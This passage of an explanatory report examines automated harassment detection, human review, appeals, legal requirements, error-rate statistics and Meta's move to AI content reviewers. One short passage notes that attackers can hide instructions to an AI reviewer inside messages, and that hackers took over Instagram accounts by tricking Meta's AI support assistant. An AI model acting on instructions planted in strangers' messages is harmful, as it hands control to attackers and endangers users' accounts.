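| Use a second reviewer for permanent suspensions | Combined judgments tested in fact-checking; panels tested with moderators |
| Track how often reviewers overrule the machine | Only reasoned |

A review tool can hide the machine's score until the reviewer has made a decision. Jain and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide before seeing it. The tool can still highlight the relevant words. At Google, highlighting words chosen by a language model raised reviewers' recall by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11, with no significant change in review time. The reviewers had volunteered, and the researchers compared two weeks of highlighting with the two weeks before, so something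 else may explain part of the gain.

If the first reviewer's judgment conflicts with a very high score, the service should send the case to another reviewer, who also can't see the score. Asking the first reviewer to reconsider would signal that the score disagreed with them, and this would bias their new judgment towards the score.

The reviewer should see earlier messages from both people, what the target reported, and the account's past violations. A strike from an earlier mistake can make an innocent person look guilty, so the screen should show the message behind each strike as well as the penalty.

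Reviewers should have to name the rule and the evidence whether they confirm or clear a flag. If only clearing requires an explanation, they will probably clear fewer people, just as participants in the emissions study rejected fewer figures when rejection took more work. But requiring an explanation doesn't guarantee independent thought. Everyone in the German experiment had to mark the legal elements and quote the post, and most people who saw a wrong suggestion on its own still chose the wrong law.

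A service could give each reviewer 50 already settled cases a month, some abusive and some innocent, without saying which they are. At three minutes each, this takes two and a half hours. A reviewer with a true error rate of 5% would get seven or more wrong in only about 1% of months, so a result that bad is a reason to look closer. The service could also measure automation bias directly by putting falsely high scores on some of the innocent cases, which is safe because no user's account is at stake.

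Known cases can also counter the low-prevalence effect. In later experiments by Wolfe and colleagues (2007), people missed fewer rare targets after short bursts of practice with frequent targets and feedback. Whether this works for harassment is an open question.

**Adding a second reviewer.** Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote was right about 81% of the time, compared with 75% for one person. In moderation itself, Koshy (2024) trained a model to predict which cases community moderators would disagree about and sent those to a panel (*Venire*). This made decisions more consistent, though not necessarily more correct. A permanent ban does enough harm to justify a second review even when nobody expects disagreement. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first decision.

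How often reviewers should overrule a detector depends on how strict it is. A good reviewer overrules about 87% of flags from the looser detector but only 14% from the stricter one. If the rate falls while the detector and the incoming cases stay the same, reviewers may have started accepting flags without checking them. The service can also hide the score in a random half of cases and show it after the first judgment in the others. If showing the score leads to more wrong decisions, the service should stop showing it.

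### What the work does to reviewers

Moderators spend their days reading threats and watching violence. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by American moderators who said the work had caused post-traumatic stress disorder and other conditions. More careful review can add to the burden, because a moderator who reads a whole conversation sees more abuse than one who reads a single message.

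*HateBuffer* (2025) tests a tool that hides the target of a hateful comment and softens its wording unless the moderator asks for the original. In a simulated task with 80 participants, people who used the tool were no less tired and felt no better than those who didn't, though they were no less accurate. They also rated the comments as less severe. That would be a problem when a reviewer has to choose between a warning and a ban, so the reviewer should read the original first.

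Shorter shifts, control over when to view disturbing images, and counselling are sensible even without proof that they improve accuracy. Automation can spare people the worst material, and Meta describes repetitive reviews of graphic content as better suited to AI. But if models take all the easy cases, human reviewers will face difficult ones all day, and a quota set for the old mix of easy and difficult cases would force them to rush.

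### Meta's move to AI reviewers

In March 2026, Meta announced that over the next few years it would use more advanced AI systems across its apps, once they consistently outperformed its current methods. It said people would still make the riskiest decisions, such as reports to the police, but that it would rely less on outside companies. These companies include Accenture, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026).

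By June, AI was already doing half of the review work. News reports differ on how widely Meta's 90% target for the end of the year applies. Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*, says it covers the vast majority of posts and ads, but The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026) limits it to specific content formats. X was far less automated in 2024, when automation alone handled only 0.25% of posts flagged for hate speech, according to the company's transparency report, cited in *HateBuffer*.

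In a November statement to the *Guardian*, quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Meta repeated its claim of 13% fewer mistakes and 10% more violations found. It added that both figures were averages from its latest tests, and that the first covered mistakes "when enforcing against violating content".

But employees told the *Guardian* that the systems struggle with nuance, particularly in languages other than English, and often remove posts that break no rule. Some teams have only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and others no longer exist, so mistakes have become harder to fix. Yet in March, Meta had said it planned to strengthen its own specialised team. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, by the digital rights organisation APC, reports that the 8,000 job cuts Meta announced in May included positions on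 its integrity teams. APC warns that weaker moderation can endanger people in countries where online abuse has led to persecution offline.

The employees are well placed to notice failures, but the cases that reach them are probably unusual, so their accounts can't establish an error rate. Meta's figures could, but its statement omits how many cases it tested, in which languages, and what counted as a mistake.

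Meta's figures could be correct even if the employees are right about nuance. Suppose human reviewers correctly remove 900 posts and wrongly remove 100. On the simplest reading of Meta's figures, its AI would correctly remove 990 and wrongly remove 87, raising precision from 90% to 92%. If 10 of the reviewers' 100 mistakes were harmless posts removed as harassment, the AI could double those to 20 and still make only 87 mistakes if it cut the other mistakes from 90 to 67. Users whose jokes were mistaken for harassment would then be worse off, even though overall precision had improved.

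AI reviewers are also a new target for attackers. The Google researchers warn that people could hide instructions to the model in a message, or hide abuse in harmless text. Hutchinson reports that hackers broke into about 20,000 Instagram accounts by tricking Meta's AI support assistant. That assistant doesn't review content, but the break-ins show the danger of letting a model act on messages from strangers.

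### Comparing models with human moderators

Independent comparisons from 2025 and 2026 don't settle the dispute. *AI vs. Human Moderators* found people more accurate, but it tested content that advertisers might avoid. In the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues, the AI was right 88% of the time, compared with 81% for a majority of human raters. But on the 280 sentences the AI was least confident about, people were right 71% of the time and the AI 61%. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89%, or 91% when people also saw the evidence the AI had found.

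This is a good argument for keeping human reviewers even when a model is better on average, though the raters were not professional moderators. The gain depends on people doing better where the model does badly. *Humans and AI respond similarly to task difficulty* (2025), which gave 1,854 American adults and six reasoning models the same moderation choices, suggests that many cases are hard for both. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), seeing a model's two most likely answers to 122 difficult questions raised people's accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right, but did not significantly raise it when the model was wrong.

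A convincing test of Meta's claim would compare its models with its trained reviewers on live cases:

1. An outside organisation draws random samples from reported posts, automatic flags and unflagged posts, with enough cases of harassment and enough from smaller languages.
2. The model and the reviewers judge each case separately, with the same conversation history and rules.
3. Experts who speak the language decide the right answer without knowing what either of them chose. They check agreements as well as disagreements, because the model and the reviewers can make the same mistake.
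4. The organisation publishes false positive rates, recall and precision for each language and kind of abuse, and the number of accounts wrongly banned as a result.

Such a test needs many cases. If 10% of human removals are wrong, a model that makes 13% fewer mistakes would be wrong in 8.7% of its removals. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the organisation would need about 7,900 removals by people and another 7,900 by the model, if it sampled them separately. It would need as many again for each language or kind of abuse in which it wanted to detect a similar difference. Detecting a large gap, such as a doubling of wrong removals in one language, would take only about 200 removals from each.

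Meta says it compares new models with its most experienced reviewers before deploying them. This is sensible, but the result depends on how Meta uses the reviewers' decisions. If it treats those decisions as the correct answers, a model can't score better than those reviewers, only better than less experienced ones. If the reviewers have seen the model's verdict, automation bias could make the model look more accurate than it is.

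Meta's published statistics may become less useful for checking its AI reviewers. Meta said in March that it had begun using AI to help measure the prevalence of violating content. If the measuring and reviewing systems make the same mistakes with a dialect, the statistics won't show them. Meta should keep a random sample that only people label, and let outsiders check it.

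## Appeals, reversals and monitoring after launch

In the running example, the looser detector and one reviewer still leave 500 innocent people suspended. Most will get their accounts back only if they appeal. Many won't, so the service also has to look for wrongful suspensions itself.

### What an appeal needs

Users can't argue against a ban if they don't know the reason for it. The notice should quote the message in question and include the details the Oversight Board asks for, such as the rule and any use of automation. It should also be hard to overlook. In *AppealMod*, Atreja, Im and colleagues (2023) tested an appeal form with the volunteer moderators of a large Reddit forum. Of the 34 banned users who completed the form in the pilot, 11 wrote that they didn't know why they had been banned, although the moderators had sent them the reason.

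The user then needs a chance to reply. Earlier research cited in the same paper found that people who could add an explanation used it to defend their actions, give context or question the rule. In a harassment case, context can decide the outcome. The user who made the joking threat about the dishes could explain it in a sentence and attach the rest of the chat.

Someone other than the original reviewer should decide an appeal, as the Oversight Board recommended in October 2025 (SMEX, 2026). Rerunning the model that made the original decision is not an independent review.

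The service should set a deadline for deciding each appeal and choose in advance what happens if it misses that deadline. For example, it could restore an account banned for insults but send a case about threats to a senior reviewer.

A service also has to keep the account's data until every route of appeal has closed. Meta told Camille Hanson, whose English-teaching business lost its accounts in March, that it would permanently delete her information. But a European user can take a suspension to an outside dispute body up to six months later, and the largest such body can take up to three months to decide. A service that deletes the data before nine months have passed may be unable to restore the account if the user wins.

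A service that wrongly removes an account has to restore it completely. *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings* (Wallace, 2026) reports that the account's administrators couldn't get in for several hours after Meta made it visible again in October. The user should get back followers, archives and any income from the account. The service should also remove the strike and mark the disputed message as cleared, so that the detector doesn't flag the same person for it again.

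### Appeals at Meta and on Reddit

In March 2026 Meta said that people would make "the final decision on appeals of account disablement". But Constantin reports that Meta also announced that month that AI would handle appeals, and that more than 60,000 users have since signed a petition asking for human review and an explanation of their bans. Meta's two statements could both be accurate if a model handles most appeals and people decide only those that are escalated. Meta's statement about final decisions doesn't give the share of appeals that reach a person.

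Meta's EU appeals process has also not let users add explanations or evidence, which the European Commission criticised in October 2025, according to Hutchinson's *Meta streamlines reporting options for EU users* (2026). On 30 November 2026 the Commission made a set of Meta's promises legally binding. Users who challenge the removal or demotion of a post will get a text box and can attach up to three files, according to The Brussels Times' *Meta commits to binding EU reporting measures* (2026). Meta has four months to comply.

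Three files may be enough to explain a joke but too few to explain a dispute that lasted months. The German site netzpolitik.org also warns that Meta's changes do not solve the problem of unjustified account suspensions (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach*).

Reddit leaves most bans to the volunteer moderators who run each forum, and requires them to accept appeals. Users can appeal easily by sending the moderators a message, but handling the appeals is hard work. Moderators permanently banned more than 4.9 million users from Reddit's forums in 2021. If one in 20 of those users appealed, moderators had about 250,000 appeals to read. In the forum that Atreja and colleagues studied, moderators didn't reply to 40% of the appeals sent in the ordinary way.

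### What the law requires

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has the most detailed rules on this subject:

- **Reasons (Article 17).** A service that removes content or suspends an account must tell the user what it did, on which facts and under which rule. It must also disclose any use of automated means and explain how to seek redress. Mass commercial spam is exempt.
- **Complaints (Article 20).** Users have at least six months to complain to the platform, free of charge. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions, and the platform can't take them "solely on the basis of automated means". People whose reports the platform rejected have the same right.
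- **Outside dispute bodies (Article 21).** Users can take the dispute to a certified independent body for little or no money. The platform must engage in good faith, but the outcome doesn't bind it.
- **Repeat offenders (Article 23).** Before suspending someone who often posts manifestly illegal content, a platform must give a warning. It must weigh the share of the person's posts that are illegal as well as the number, which protects people who post a lot.
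- **Published error rates (Articles 15 and 42).** Platforms must report complaints, reversals, and indicators of the accuracy and possible error rate of their automated systems. The very largest must break the accuracy figures down by EU language.

Companies with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of no more than €10 million are exempt from most of these requirements, but they must still give reasons.

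The Digital Services Act (DSA) allows platforms to suspend people automatically. It requires human involvement only when someone complains, and even then a model could draft the decision and an employee could approve it with little scrutiny. Article 15 doesn't define an error rate, so a platform could publish a number that depends mostly on who appeals.

Meta refused Hanson any further review. Because she runs her business from Portugal, she could still have taken her case to an out-of-court dispute body under Article 21 of the EU's Digital Services Act. Article 20 requires platforms to tell users about this option.

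European data protection law also covers the earlier decision to suspend an account. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. If a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

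Dutch courts have applied Article 22 of the GDPR to online accounts. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that Uber's deactivation of drivers' accounts counted as automated because humans played little more than a symbolic part in the decision. In 2024 the Amsterdam District Court found that X had broken the same article by automatically making the account of Danny Mekić, a legal researcher, harder to find. A permanent ban from an account that someone relies on for a living would probably count as a significant effect too. Reviewers who approve flags without reading them may therefore put a platform in breach of the article, as well as failing to catch false positives. Britain loosened its own version of the rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025.

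Britain's Online Safety Act lets users complain about removals and suspensions, and the regulator Ofcom publishes codes of practice on how services can comply. Services may comply in other ways, but following the codes counts as compliance. The first codes on illegal content, from December 2024, cover automated detection mainly for matching images against known child sexual abuse material. Under the codes, services that do this should balance precision against recall and have people review an appropriate proportion of the matches. After a successful appeal, a service should restore the user to their earlier position and, where possible, stop its software from taking down the same content again. These rules are also sensible for a harassment classifier, although the image-matching provision doesn't cover one.

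### How often appeals succeed

In the Digital Services Act's first two years, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions across all platforms in the EU, and platforms reversed 30% of them (the overturn rate), according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026).

Outside bodies reverse more moderation decisions. The largest set of detailed figures comes from Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026), which covers April 2025 to March 2026. The Centre is a certified dispute body that handles cases about Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube, Threads and Pinterest. It asks the platform for the disputed content and decides whether the platform followed its own rules.

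| Decisions the Centre reviewed | Number | Overturned |
|---|---|---|
| All cases | 2,907 | 59% |
| Content the platform removed | almost 600 | 52% |
| Content the platform left up | more than 2,100 | 63% |
| Suspended accounts | fewer than 150 | 35% |
| Content removed as harassment or bullying | 40 | 43% |
| Reported harassment or bullying left up | 79 | 37% |

For harassment, the platforms were wrong in both directions in roughly four cases out of ten, though the samples are small.

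These are only the cases in which the Centre saw the content. In another 7,378 cases, or 72% of all its decisions, the platform sent nothing, and the Centre found for the user by default. Counting those as reversals would give an overturn rate of 88%.

The figure for suspended accounts is the least reliable in the table. Meta supplied the content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts, so the Centre could judge only about 2% of them, and which ones depended on Meta's cooperation. If Meta found it easier to supply the content when it justified the suspension, the true share of bad suspensions among all the eligible disputes is higher than 35%. In some cases the platforms said they couldn't locate the content that had led to the suspension.

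Winning may not help users much either. Cases take the Centre 65 days on average. TikTok did act when the Centre found that the content for which it had suspended a Romanian user was not hate speech. But after more than 1,000 decisions on content reported by three civil society groups, the Centre knew of only a handful that the platforms had carried out. The Centre also doesn't take cases about hacked accounts or child sexual abuse material. Both exclusions would apply to a European in the position of Athenia Rodney, whose accounts Meta deleted over such material after hackers had seized them.

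### Why an overturn rate is not an error rate

Meta's latest precision figures mean about 9% of its Facebook removals are mistakes, while EU platforms reverse 30% of appealed decisions and the Appeals Centre reverses 59%. All three numbers could be right, because people who appeal aren't a random sample of everyone a platform has punished.

In the running example, the service suspends 1,402 people, 500 of them innocent, so its true error rate is 36%. Suppose 30% of the innocent users and 10% of the harassers appeal. Among these appeals, a careful reviewer reverses 90% of the wrong suspensions and, by mistake, 10% of the correct ones. The table compares this service with one where appealing is so easy that 60% of each group does it, and with one where a careless reviewer reverses only 20% of the wrong suspensions and 2% of the correct ones.

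| | Appeals from innocent users | Appeals from harassers | Reversals | Overturn rate | Innocent users still suspended |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 150 | 90 | 144 | 60% | 365 |
| Careful reviewer, easy appeals | 300 | 541 | 324 | 39% | 230 |
| Careless reviewer | 150 | 90 | 32 | 13% | 470 |

The true error rate is 36% in every row. The careless service has the lowest overturn rate and leaves the most innocent people suspended, so a manager rewarded for a low overturn rate has a reason to make appeals worse. Easy appeals also lower the overturn rate, but they restore twice as many innocent people. However, they let about 54 harassers back in, compared with nine.

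The odds form of Bayes' rule explains the gap:

odds that an appellant is innocent = odds that a suspended user is innocent × (appeal rate of innocent users ÷ appeal rate of harassers)

At the appeal rates in the first row, innocent people are three times as likely to appeal as guilty ones. The odds of innocence therefore rise from 500 to 902 among all those flagged to 1,500 to 902 among those who appeal, so about 62% of appeals come from innocent people. If 9% of a platform's removals are mistakes and wronged users are five times as likely to appeal as users whose content was rightly removed, a third of appeals will be justified, and the overturn rate should be about 30%.

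Reversals give a rough minimum for the share of suspensions that were wrong. If the service in the first row reverses 144 of 1,402 suspensions, and most of those reversals are right, at least about a tenth of its suspensions were wrong. The true share is more than three times that, but the service could learn this only by auditing randomly chosen suspensions. An audit of 400 cases would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.

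### The AppealMod experiment

Easy appeals take up reviewers' time, so some services deliberately make appealing harder. Atreja and colleagues tested this approach from April to August 2022 on r/pics, a Reddit forum for photographs with more than 29 million members. A banned user who wrote to the moderators got an automatic reply with a link to a form. The moderators saw the appeal only after the user completed the form.

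On the form, users had to copy the reason for the ban, describe in their own words the rule they had broken, explain what had led them to break it and say what they would do differently. They also had to choose which of five comments the forum should allow. Users who finished the form took a median of just under five minutes.

The researchers randomly assigned 880 appealing users either to the form or to Reddit's usual process.

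| | Usual process | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals sent | 438 | 442 |
| Appeals the moderators saw | 438 | 131 |
| Toxic appeals the moderators saw | 58 | 5 |
| Appeals the moderators answered | 263 | 105 |
| Appeals granted | 48 | 42 |

The form kept 70% of appeals away from the moderators, including nearly all the abusive ones, and the moderators still granted almost as many appeals as before. Users whose first message resembled previously successful appeals were also more likely to complete the form. The moderators, volunteers who receive insults every day, have good reason to like this, and they asked to use the form for everyone.

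But the experiment was too small to show that the form is harmless. Moderators granted 11.0% of appeals under the usual process and 9.5% with the form. The 95% interval for the difference runs from a drop of about 5.5 percentage points to a rise of about 2.5, so the form may have had no effect or may have prevented up to half of the appeals that would otherwise have succeeded.

The paper's counts don't support its other conclusion, that the users who gave up were insincere or toxic. Of the 311 people who abandoned the form, 259 had written a first message that the classifier did not rate as toxic. Some of them were surely insincere, but others may have struggled with English, the form's only language, or been unable to face dealing again with the people who had banned them. The researchers acknowledge that they can't tell, because they collected no information about who the users were.

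A more fundamental problem with using the form to correct false positives is that a successful appeal on r/pics often means that moderators forgave someone who had broken a rule and understood it. An innocent person has no rule-breaking to describe and nothing to do differently, so their honest answers look like a lack of remorse. The form therefore favours people who are good at apologising, which the falsely accused may not be.

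A toxicity score is also a poor filter for appeals, because anyone appealing a harassment ban is likely to quote the disputed message. In the researchers' example, a user quoted an old outburst to express regret for it, and Perspective scored the new message at 0.8.

A service that needs some friction in its appeals process should ask users, in their own language, what the automated system got wrong, and require only the account name. It should count unfinished appeals by language and have someone read a random sample of them. If many of those appeals were justified, the friction has saved time but harmed innocent users.

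A difficult reporting process has the same drawback for targets of harassment. In the EU, reporting illegal content on Facebook or Instagram currently takes 11 to 20 clicks, and Meta's new commitments require it to cut this to two.

### Audits and alarms

Appeals reveal only some mistakes, so a service also needs to audit its own decisions. Each month, someone who wasn't involved in the original decisions should re-examine a random sample of suspensions, without seeing the automated system's score, and another sample of accounts that nobody flagged. At ten minutes a case, reviewing 100 suspensions takes about 17 hours. A sample of that size is enough to notice if a third of suspensions are wrong, but not to measure small changes in the error rate.

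The service should also compute these results separately for each language and, as far as it can, for each dialect and group. Meta says its newer AI systems cover languages spoken by 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before, but covering a language doesn't guarantee accuracy in it. The Slovak association digiQ took posts, mostly in Slovak, that attacked Roma, Muslims and other groups to the Appeals Centre after platforms had left them up. The Centre overturned the platforms' decisions in 84% of the cases it could review. Because digiQ chose the posts, this figure doesn't measure how often the platforms miss hate speech in Slovak, but it is a strong reason to check.

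Sudden faults require alarms because audits are too slow to catch them. Which numbers to watch depends on the detector. The looser detector in the running example flags 10,940 accounts a month, or about 365 a day. If a bug doubled its false positives, flags would jump to almost 700 a day, which would be obvious on a chart.

The stricter detector flags only about 35 accounts a day, three or four of them innocent. If its false positives doubled, flags would rise to about 39 a day. That is well within the usual variation of about six either way, so an alarm on the number of flags would not go off. But the number of flags that reviewers clear would rise from about 35 a week to 58, and chance alone would rarely push it above 53. A service with a better detector therefore has to rely more on the share of flags that reviewers clear.

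A surge in flags may also reflect a real increase in abuse. After a Champions League match between Liverpool and Galatasaray in March 2026, Instagram users compared Black footballers to monkeys, and a non-profit organisation sent the Appeals Centre hundreds of disputes over the racist comments. A detector that flagged ten times as many comments as usual that night would have been working correctly. When a surge triggers the alarm, someone should read 50 of the new flags before deciding whether the software or users' behaviour has changed.

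The service shouldn't use the raw number of appeals to switch anything off automatically, because a group of banned harassers could disable the detector by all appealing at once. Reversals that a human reviewer has confirmed are much harder to fake.

### Meta's bug of late 2025

In March 2026 Meta disclosed that a bug had more than doubled its false positives "during a very brief period" of the last quarter of 2025. It said its rate of mistakes had otherwise stayed the same. In this one-sentence statement, Meta did not say which system failed, how long the failure lasted, how many people it affected or whether Meta restored what it had removed.

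The bug could still have caused many wrong removals. In the previous quarter, Meta wrongly removed roughly 580,000 items a day. If the bug doubled that rate for three days, it would have caused about 1.7 million extra wrong removals but raised the quarter's total by only 3%. The three days are a guess, and the real figure may be far lower or higher. Outsiders learned of the bug only months later.

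Meta deserves some credit for mentioning the problem, but its disclosure would be more useful if it included the dates, the number of wrong decisions and the share reversed. People whose posts were removed during that period would then have a reason to appeal.

### Rolling out, rolling back and reinstating

Meta says it tests each new model in several phases and monitors it continuously after launch. Releasing a new version to a small share of users first limits the damage from a serious bug. If a new version of the looser detector went to 5% of accounts, a bug that made it flag everyone would affect 50,000 people instead of a million.

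A small release can't reveal a subtle fault, though. With the stricter detector, a release to 5% of accounts produces about five false positives a month. If a bad update doubled that to ten or eleven, nobody could rule out chance.

The service can learn much more by running the new version silently alongside the old one on all accounts and reviewing the cases where they disagree. Suppose both versions flag the same 1,000 accounts, the new one alone flags another 120, and the old one alone flags another 56. Staff need to label only those 176 accounts to find out which version is better, because the two versions agree on the rest.

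The old version of the system should stay ready for use after launch. If reviewers reject far more flags than usual, the system should stop automatic suspensions, return to the old version and send new cases to the review queue. This switch can be automatic because it is easy to undo. A false alarm causes a few hours of extra work and slower action against real harassers, whose messages the service can still hide in the meantime.

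Rolling back a faulty detector doesn't reinstate the people it has already suspended. To find them, the service must have recorded the detector version, score and threshold for every suspension, and whether a person approved it. It can then reinstate everyone affected without waiting for appeals.

The severity of the fault determines whether to restore the accounts at once or review each case first. Suppose a faulty update suspended all 10,940 accounts that the looser detector flags. Reviewing them would take 547 hours, and nine in ten belong to innocent users. Reinstating them all would let 950 harassers back in. Usually, the best approach would be to restore all the accounts immediately except those with a credible threat or a recent confirmed violation, which reviewers would check first.

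The service then has to check that the accounts work, for instance by counting each day how many cleared accounts are still restricted, which would have helped Discord. It should check again a week later in case any have been banned again. Constantin describes how Meta restored an influencer's account, banned it again within days, this time over copyright, and then restored it.

### How retraining can preserve mistakes

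Services retrain their detectors to keep up with new slang and new kinds of abuse. Past decisions are a tempting source of labels because they cost nothing extra. A developer might label every unreversed suspension as harassment and every account without a suspension as harmless.

In the example with a careful appeal reviewer, 1,258 people remain suspended after appeals, and 365 of them (29%) are innocent. The new detector learns from all 1,258 as examples of harassers. The innocent people aren't a random sample, since they include those whose jokes or dialect misled both the detector and the reviewer, and those who didn't appeal because the form was in the wrong language. The new detector learns to associate their writing with harassment, flags more of them, and produces the next round of labels.

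Missed abuse disappears from the data in a similar way. Suppose 200 more people start harassing others with a coded insult that is new to the detector. It flags none of them, so no reviewer labels them and they enter the training data as harmless. True recall drops from 95% to 79%, because the service now catches 950 of 1,200 harassers. But if the team tests the detector only on cases that reviewers have seen, measured recall doesn't change.

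Retraining only on cases that a person has reviewed removes some of the careless labels but not the selection bias. The old detector flagged those cases, so they include little of the abuse it misses. Reviewers may also have seen its score before they decided, and where they simply agree with it, the new model is trained to repeat the old one's decisions.

The audits can help avoid this problem because the service chooses those cases at random and people judge them without seeing the score. A developer can add them to the training data and weight each one by the number of accounts it represents. One innocent dialect speaker from a sample of unflagged accounts may then count as hundreds, which helps to offset the wrongly labelled ones. Reversed suspensions are also useful examples of harmless accounts, particularly the kind that the detector gets wrong. A suspension that nobody appealed should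 count as unlabelled until a person has checked it. The team should also keep some audited cases out of training and test every new version on them, or it will have no independent evidence that the detector has improved.
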